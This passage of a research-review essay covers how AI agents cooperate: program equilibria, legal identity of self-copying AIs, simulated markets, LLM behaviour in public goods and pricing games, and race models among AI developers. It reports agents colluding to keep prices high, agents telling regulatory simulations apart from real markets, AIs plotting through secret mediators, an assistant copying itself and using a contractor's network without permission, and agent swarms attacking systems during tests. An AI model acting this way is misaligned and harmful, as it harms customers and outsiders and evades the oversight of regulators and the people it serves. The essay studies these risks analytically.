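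Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Cooperation became almost complete under repetition, mediators and contracts. Without a mechanism, there was little cooperation to begin with, and most of it disappeared. This is encouraging, since users will presumably abandon agents that lose them money. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models. It did not include new agents designed to exploit the survivors, and newcomers destroyed cooperation in the evolutionary models described earlier.

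### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might also cooperate without a mediator or a contract if they can inspect each other. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Suppose A and B both submit this program for the prisoner's dilemma: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. This works even if the game is played only once.

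It is also fragile, because one extra space in A's program would make both defect. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program, which cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If both players submit it, each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain has 100 levels on average, and every program above the last one copies that move. Against this program, a player whose program always defects gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

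It's much harder to do this with neural networks. An LLM agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on its user's instructions, and nobody can reliably predict it by reading them. Two copies of one model with different instructions would fail a test for identical programs. Simulation is more promising because an agent can run another agent without understanding it. But companies and users would have to share models and instructions they normally keep secret, and running an LLM 100 times for one decision could be expensive. Each agent would also need assurance that the program it had simulated was the one that would act.

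Learning to cooperate is another obstacle. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning methods led to mutual defection even when the agents could read each other's programs. Tewolde describes a later study of LLM agents, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which agents received a score for how similar their decisions were to their partner's. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but whether the score was meaningful or arbitrary made little difference. An agent could presumably exploit others by faking a high score.

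Simulation could also help regulators. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a financial regulator that places copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange and charges real fines for misconduct there. Suppose a banned strategy earns 2 in the real market and brings a fine of 10 in the simulation. An agent that thinks there is a 20 percent chance it is in the simulation expects to gain 1.6 and lose 2 from using it, so it follows the rule. But the fines deter only agents that can't tell the simulation from the real market. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road.

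### Which copy defected?

AI defectors are harder to identify than human ones, because an AI can quickly copy itself and then delete the copy. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wireless network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

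Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin identity", which connects an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick identity", which establishes which AIs share the same goals and should count as one agent. Thin identity resembles the rules that require banks to know their customers. Thin identity isn't enough when the owner took reasonable care and couldn't have predicted what the AI would do. To deter the AI itself, the law has to impose the loss on the group of AIs that pursued the gain.

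Suppose the assistant and its seventeen copies share one goal, and each holds a deposit of 1. If one copy gains 2 by defecting and a court can seize only that copy's deposit, the group still gains 1. A court that treated all eighteen as one agent could seize enough to make the defection unprofitable. But if the copies had different goals, the court would be punishing seventeen of them for a defection they didn't want or gain from.

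Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Its official actions would need a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace them to the A-corp and its owners. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to act for the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, so it will want to share control of an A-corp only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that share control carelessly will waste their resources and fail. The survivors should act like single agents with something to lose, so the threat of damages should deter them as it deters ordinary companies.

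That may take a long time, and a badly run A-corp could do a lot of harm before it failed. An AI could also run its riskiest projects through an A-corp that owned almost nothing, much as people use shell companies. A compulsory deposit would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't reveal that two apparently separate A-corps were working toward the same goal. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and should be banned. Such businesses could also move to the most lenient country. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit this by setting conditions for access to American markets and computing power.

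### A simulated market with eight sets of rules

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider range of institutions in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all based on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit they consumed of the other two. So they had to trade, but an agent could defect by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Agents could always talk to each other and remember past trades. During the 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added sixteen "trolls", simple programs that always defected.

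| Rules | Average earnings per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator for agents who delegate a trade | 1,556 |
| Agents choose whom they can trade with | 1,352 |
| Top-down regulator | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to sanction each other | 685 |

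The regulator monitored every agent and escalated from warnings to fines and then a three-round suspension. One trigger was defecting in more than 40 percent of trades over five rounds. Under the sanctions rule, an agent could spend 1 to take 3 from any other agent. The regulator's market earned nearly twice as much as the one with sanctions, and its gains were the most evenly spread of all eight markets.

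Ng and Shen's explanation for why sanctions failed, that agents left the cost of punishment to others, can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had paid for sanctions, agents should have earned about as much as they did with communication only. But in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived, they earned 189 with sanctions and 318 with communication only. Either honest agents were punishing each other or the threat of sanctions was discouraging trade. Each sanction also destroyed 4 units of value, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, whereas a mediated trade left nothing to punish.

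Contracts, the best mechanism in CoopEval, did worse here than communication alone. Agents could still trade without a contract, but they completed only 2,717 trades, against 12,563 with communication alone. Ng and Shen attribute this partly to the extra steps of proposing, reviewing and signing each contract, and partly to agents' fear of the penalty. Agents rejected 30 percent of the proposed contracts or let them expire, and they breached 21 percent of those that came due. Agents in CoopEval only had to choose one contract for a single game, so its results may not carry over well to markets where negotiation takes time.

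Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so the 6.5 percent difference between the regulator and communication alone could easily be due to chance. They then attacked the mediator's market with LLM trolls, trying six versions of the trolls' instructions. In the most damaging version, the trolls combined true facts about past trades with unprovable claims about a partner's motives, and sent many bait offers. This reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3 percent. But the first version increased them by 14 percent, which may mean that earnings vary between single runs by about as much as the most damaging attack reduced them.

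### Running and enforcing the mechanism

In both experiments, the software that ran the game also enforced its rules, so the mediator followed its plan and nobody could avoid a fine. Outside a simulation, somebody has to run the mediator, and a court or a third party that holds the money has to enforce the contract.

A mediator can be a simple program. The one for the prisoner's dilemma needs only two rules, so agents could check it even if they couldn't understand each other. But they would still have to trust the operator of the computer it ran on. If A bribes the operator to defect for A and cooperate for B, A gains 2. An operator that earns a fee of 0.01 on each of 1,000 deals a day makes 10 a day, so a bribe of 2 wouldn't be worth losing the business for, but a bribe of a million would.

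Contracts have a similar limit, because they deter defection only if the defector would have to pay at least as much as it gains, and so has that much to lose. A deposit could secure ordinary trades, but no deposit would deter an AI that expected to seize everything, including the deposit. Repeated interaction needs no enforcer, but it also fails to deter an AI that expects defection to give it a permanent advantage. These mechanisms are therefore much better suited to everyday dealings between AIs than to preventing the first strikes discussed in the previous section.

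### Cartels and coups

The theorem covers outcomes that every *player* prefers, but the players may be cooperating at someone else's expense. In the petrol example, a station that undercuts its neighbour earns $1,900 a day instead of $1,000. A contract that makes it pay the neighbour $900 would remove the gain, and a mediator that sets both prices would also work. Neither requires the owners to be patient. Courts refuse to enforce such an agreement, but a program that held the stations' deposits could.

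Mediators could also help AIs plot against people. In the earlier example of a plot that needs all 20 AIs to join, each AI had reason to fear that some of the others wouldn't. If a secret mediator acted only once all 20 had delegated to it, the risk of acting alone would no longer deter them, though any of them could still report the plot.

Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the danger of collusion and recommend caution in using their research. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people want pricing algorithms to compete, and that some AI safety methods depend on AIs competing with each other. A designer could refuse to provide mediators or contracts in those settings, and a regulator could inspect the ones that platforms offer openly. Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", which would document a mechanism's guarantees, test results and known safety failures. The cards should help platforms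 avoid mechanisms that make collusion easy, but they wouldn't stop agents from writing their own mediator.

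## How current AI agents behave in cooperation experiments

The arguments for repeated interaction and for institutions both assume that agents respond to incentives. Researchers have begun to test this assumption on LLM agents by having them play games that economists designed for people. Researchers still disagree about whether the agents sustain cooperation unaided and whether sanctions work on them as they do on people. Results vary a lot between models, and developers replace models within months, so most findings can safely be applied only to the models tested.

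### Cooperation without sanctions

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five copies of the same model play each 20-round public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens a round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.6. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own total earnings. The agents couldn't talk to or punish each other. The games were run in June 2026, though most of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

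| Model | How often agents contributed anything | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

Claude scored 100 percent while keeping half its tokens, because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation here. If every agent gives 10 tokens, the group gets only half of the possible gain from cooperating. The scores also vary between the study's experiments. Without messages or a manager, Gemini's cooperation rate was 96 percent in this experiment and 55.5 percent in another. Each condition had at most five trials, with no estimate of how much they varied, so only the large differences between models mean much.

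Even without any enforcement, average cooperation rose from 59 to 92 percent when agents could post public messages, and Claude's contributions doubled to 20 tokens. With private messages alone, average cooperation was 70 percent.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. It compared ordinary LLMs with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The experiment was modelled on one by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven agents played 15 rounds, with the usual 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6. The instructions explained the rules but set no goal. In the table, a free rider is an agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

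| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
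| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Each of the five reasoning entries contributed less than any of the four ordinary models, but the two o1 models did most of the heavy free riding. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run. The experiment, run between January and March 2025, therefore doesn't establish that reasoning itself undermines cooperation, and it provides little evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

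o1-mini explained its choices with the textbook game theory argument that, without sanctions, nothing makes the others contribute, so contributing nothing earns the most. That supports the view that such agents need an institution. But o1-mini also chose the group without sanctions 72 percent of the time, whereas nearly all the people in the original experiment ended up in the group with sanctions. An institution that agents can decline to join would therefore have done little to constrain o1-mini.

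### How agents use and respond to punishment

Every LLM that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Llama gave about 17 rewards for each punishment, and GPT-4o almost never punished. A reward cost the giver 1 token and added 1 to the recipient's payoff, so it only transferred tokens, while a punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The possibility of punishment may still have influenced the agents, but actual punishment can't explain much of the ordinary models' cooperation.

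*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, provides a more direct test. Teo had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play the four-player, ten-round game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had given to students. In one version, agents could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another player. The table shows average contributions in the last round.

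| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens but did not raise the AI agents' contributions at any model size. The agents had room to give more, since the largest model kept 12 of its 20 tokens.

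Part of the reason is that the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low ones. In humans, this antisocial punishment is partly revenge, but here the amount of punishment an agent received had almost no relation to how much it gave out in the next round. At two of those sizes, the models punished high contributors more even in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

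The 32B model did punish low contributors. If Teo's estimate counts punishment points, an agent that kept all 20 tokens received about 5 more points than one that gave them all. Those extra points would take away 15 tokens, while keeping the tokens gained the agent only 12. That penalty would be large enough to deter a selfish player, but contributions didn't rise, so the agents seem not to have adjusted to it.

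This is good evidence against assuming that peer punishment will carry over from people to machines. Ng and Shen's simulated market supports the same conclusion, since DeepSeek-V3 agents that could pay to sanction each other earned less than agents that could only talk. But Qwen 2.5 is a family of fairly small models from 2024. Teo also warns that the targeting results changed with the wording of the sanction, and that the software recorded replies it couldn't read as zero punishment.

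In an experiment by Seyedin and colleagues, central enforcement may have added very little to the cooperation that messages alone produced. One agent acted as manager. Only the manager could see individual contributions, and each round it had 10 tokens to spend on punishing and 10 on rewarding. Each token took 3 from another agent or gave it 3. With a manager, Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 percent and Qwen's from zero to between 56 and 76 percent. But the groups with managers could also send messages, unlike the baseline groups, and messages alone had already brought Grok to 95 percent and Qwen to 62 percent.

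Mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. Groups of five different models cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time under an elected manager. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, and by half a point in the only group that didn't. A single agent that never contributes lowers the rate in a group of five by 20 points, so the larger drops are roughly what Qwen's defection alone would cause. A manager seems to restrain a persistent defector, as supporters of institutions would expect.

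Keeping the manager accountable was harder. When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o, five of the six, offered private deals to win votes. The parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Single-model groups never replaced their first manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues think managers usually kept their jobs because the challengers split the vote. Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to the users would be hard to satisfy if agents voted this way.

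### Contributing at any level of risk

An agent that always gives half its tokens looks cooperative in a group of its own copies, even though it doesn't give in expectation of repayment. To separate habits from responses to incentives, Huynh, Pham and colleagues varied the stakes in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026). The study covers 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

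Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability the players know. Reaching the target with equal contributions costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10 percent and 4 units when it is 90 percent. The group therefore does better by reaching the target than by contributing nothing only if the risk is above 50 percent.

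Every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and Grok contributed much more than the group needed. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to the level of risk, reaching the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent.

The results at zero risk are the most telling, because a contribution there protects nobody and only costs the player money. Claude still gave 20.9 units, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Neither caution nor concern for others explains these contributions, though a very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

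Wording accounts for part of this. The standard instructions told the agents that the group "must" reach the target, and removing that language changed little. When the instructions added that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at 10 percent risk. Only Luna roughly followed the incentives under this wording, giving 7.7 units at 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent. When the researchers asked separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and Luna usually answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, although their contributions under the standard instructions did not.

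These results weaken the case that current agents sustain tacit cooperation in the sense the theory requires. Much of what looks like tacit cooperation may be a habit of contributing an equal share. Such a habit doesn't depend on patience or good monitoring, but it can be easy to exploit.

Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever models earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, copying favoured Qwen, because the player who contributes least in a group always earns the most. At 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly an equal share, at moderate and high risk. Commercial pressure on AI agents could therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on which agents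 they compete with.

### When the last round is known

Selfish players who know which round is last can reason backward from it and conclude that they should defect, but people learn this reasoning only slowly. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents learn it too. In societies of five agents running the same model, every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents then played further series of matches, with access to anonymous totals of past choices. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1).

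The LLM agents didn't reliably follow the usual human pattern of cooperating for several rounds and then defecting until the end. Some defected early and apparently at random, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in a related experiment suggests one cause. The model often calculated the expected payoff for a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 4*p* + 1, so defecting is always worth more. The calculation is correct for one round but ignores how the partner will react in later ones.

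Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice in a single round might not give the highest total. The reasoning model that received it began defecting later and cooperated more stably, while the instruction-tuned model hardly changed. Some agents that defect may therefore be able to sustain cooperation but need prompting to look ahead. This modestly supports the view that repeated interaction is enough to sustain cooperation, at least for agents with suitable instructions.

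Telling two of the five agents to keep cooperating whatever happened also made the other three cooperate more when the agents were reasoning models, but not when they were Llama or Gemma. Against partners programmed to be generous or exploitative, Llama cooperated 28 percentage points more often after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A trigger strategy works only if defection brings retaliation, so an agent that responds this way gives its partners little reason to cooperate.

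Teo's largest model, the 32B version, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when there were exactly ten rounds. But when the instructions announced the final round, it contributed its usual amount in all but one setting.

Qwen3-235B stopped contributing at the end of the collective-risk game, against its own interests. After six agents have each paid 2 units for nine rounds, the pool holds 108, so every agent's last payment is needed. At 90 percent risk, an agent that skips it can expect 2.2 units instead of a certain 20. Most Qwen agents skipped it anyway, and groups of them reached the target in 2 percent of games. When one Qwen agent replaced one of six Gemini agents, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, although groups of only Gemini agents had never failed.

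Larger models may follow the backward reasoning that the small models failed to follow. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models above Qwen 2.5's scale did defect in the last round. If more capable agents reason this way reliably, knowing when the interaction will end will undermine their cooperation more than it undermines cooperation between people.

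### Keeping prices high

Pricing agents provide the best evidence that AI systems can sustain cooperation unaided, though their cooperation harms customers. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in each situation. They learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them, so it wasn't clear that real firms would use them.

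LLMs need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two LLM agents in the same simulated market. Each agent set a price in each of 300 periods and saw its rival's prices but couldn't send messages. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation.

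Under the demand formula, if each unit costs 1 to produce, firms that compete in a single period charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the other can earn about 41 for one period by undercutting it. If the punishment for undercutting is a permanent return to competition, high prices are an equilibrium at any discount factor above roughly 0.4, so the temptation to defect is fairly weak.

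Fish and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 play 21 pricing games with each of two sets of instructions. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both. The firms' profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. Prices were lower under the other set, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The revised paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable reasoning model.

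To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers restarted games from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, which looks very much like a trigger strategy. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so fear of one probably only partly explains the high prices.

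As in Perth, the market had few sellers and everyone could see every price. The experiment therefore supports the claim that repeated interaction is enough under those conditions, but it does not show that repeated interaction would work in a large group or with poor monitoring.

Antitrust law has difficulty with this kind of cooperation. The Sherman Act, the main American cartel statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and two agents that only watch each other's prices haven't made an agreement in the usual sense. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that several firms share, but it also requires an agreement or coercion. Prosecutors are nevertheless warning companies not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did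 it' is not compliance." He meant that a company can't claim a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions made a large difference to prices, so checking the instructions for signs of intent would not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes monitoring the market instead, with one program that looks for signs of collusion and another that escalates the penalties. Its review of earlier work also describes a form of tacit collusion in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents.

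Cooperation between agents can harm outsiders in other ways. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents being tested had cooperated in an attack that nobody had authorised.

### Whether toy games say much about advanced agents

Some researchers in cooperative AI doubt that simple games reveal much about how advanced agents will behave. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in models' training data, and the tokens they play for are worth nothing to them. A real agent can also do far more than choose between two moves. These researchers would rather study properties that carry over across settings, such as whether an agent keeps promises, retaliates when exploited, or changes its behaviour when the incentives change.

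A single cooperation score would have missed how the agents' behaviour varied across these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were almost indistinguishable in the basic public goods game, but only Claude traded favours for votes. Adding one sentence about the agent's goal changed what several models did when the risk was zero.

But researchers still have to measure an agent's properties, and a well-designed game is one way to do it. Jung and colleagues measured retaliation separately from overall cooperation, and Huynh and colleagues checked whether agents went on paying after the outcome was settled. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that behaviour in such games predicts how well teams of LLMs do scientific work. In one of its games, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the group's lowest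 effort, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, but if one player switches to 0, the other nine each lose 10.

That is useful evidence that toy games aren't meaningless, but it is less informative about defection because members of a scientific team mostly want the same result. The pricing experiments are closer to a real conflict of interest and to current practice. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

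The objection is strongest for the first strikes that worry critics of existing institutions, because none of these games lets an agent gain a permanent advantage by defecting. An agent that contributes its share when a few tokens are at stake might behave very differently if it could take everything.

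## Whether AI developers and states can slow down together

The companies and states that build advanced AI may be in a race that one of them can win permanently. If so, they can't rely on punishing a defector afterwards. In other respects they are well placed to cooperate without an agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI lead the field, which makes four companies, as many as there were big petrol chains in Perth. The two states that matter most are the United States and China. The companies and states watch their rivals closely, and nobody knows which round will be the last.

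### A race that rewards carelessness

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum M, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because caution takes time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

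A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − g. Overtaking is worth about s − g to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

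s ≤ g/e.

The leader chooses the safest level that meets this condition. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity fell to 0.5, the level would rise to 0.6.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01/M, and each win it takes from a rival is worth es to it. But the cut also makes its own victories riskier, which lowers its payoff by 0.01 in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = M/(ne), and if that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses c/(1 + e(n − 1)), capped at 1.

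These formulas give the following chances of disaster when M is 2 and enmity is 1:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra rivals make this race more dangerous because they narrow the leader's expected lead and leave each team with less to lose by being reckless. Information makes it more dangerous because teams that know they are neck and neck abandon caution, while a team that knows it is far ahead can't be more than fully safe. (With less enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but knowing nothing is always at least as safe as either.)

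This is compatible with the theory of repeated games, in which better monitoring usually helps, because the race happens only once and the teams learn who is ahead but not who is being careful. If they could check each other's safety and respond to what they found, each could be careful on the condition that the others were too. An inspector of a pacing agreement should therefore ideally reveal whether a company is keeping to it, but not how close the company is to winning.

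### When losing control is worse than losing

A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe of anyone who thinks the disaster might kill them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a newer two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning.

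An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and that two players who both pause can expect 50 each. A player who races alone loses control 20 percent of the time and otherwise wins. If both race, they lose control 30 percent of the time and otherwise have equal chances of winning. Losing control hurts both players equally.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Pause while the other races | Both race |
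|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | −20 | 5 |
| 200 | 50 | 40 | −40 | −25 |
| 400 | 50 | 0 | −80 | −85 |

When the harm from losing control is set at 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both players race, a case known in the Leuven model as Preemption. At 200, each player prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In this case, called Trust, a player should pause if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will. At 400, pausing is better whatever the other player does, and the case is called Safe Harmony. In a fourth case, Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

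The race therefore need not be a social dilemma. If developers fear losing control as much as many of them say, they may be in the Trust case, where they mainly lack assurance about each other and talking could help a lot. A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If winning were worth 200 and an equal share 100, a loss of 200 would put both players back in the prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express quotes President Donald Trump's remark, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and points out that this belief leaves the least room for agreement.

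### What the companies said in 2026

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause development of any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves the same way, giving up some of its lead for safety until it has no lead left.

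In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. In the Trust case, such common knowledge is valuable in itself.

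The signatories agreed on less than the statement suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

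- Each company admits outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, who check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

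The leading rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" after an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 pm, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 pm that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Like BP's price changes in Perth, these were public signals about what each company might do if the others did the same. But BP risked losing customers at 38 petrol stations to send its signal, while posting on social media carried no such risk. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government.

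Several critics thought the plan would mainly protect the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a handful of powerful firms in one country would set limits for everyone. The Perth cartel is a good reason to take this concern seriously, since the chains' cooperation was stable and drivers paid higher prices as a result. But the danger could still be real, since a leader can gain from a rule that everyone else also needs.

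Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't join in. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. If he is right that each company has enough reason to be careful alone, there is no dilemma to solve. Otherwise, one large company outside the arrangement could catch up with those inside it. Amodei's answer is regulation, which would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

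### Whether the pauses were cooperation

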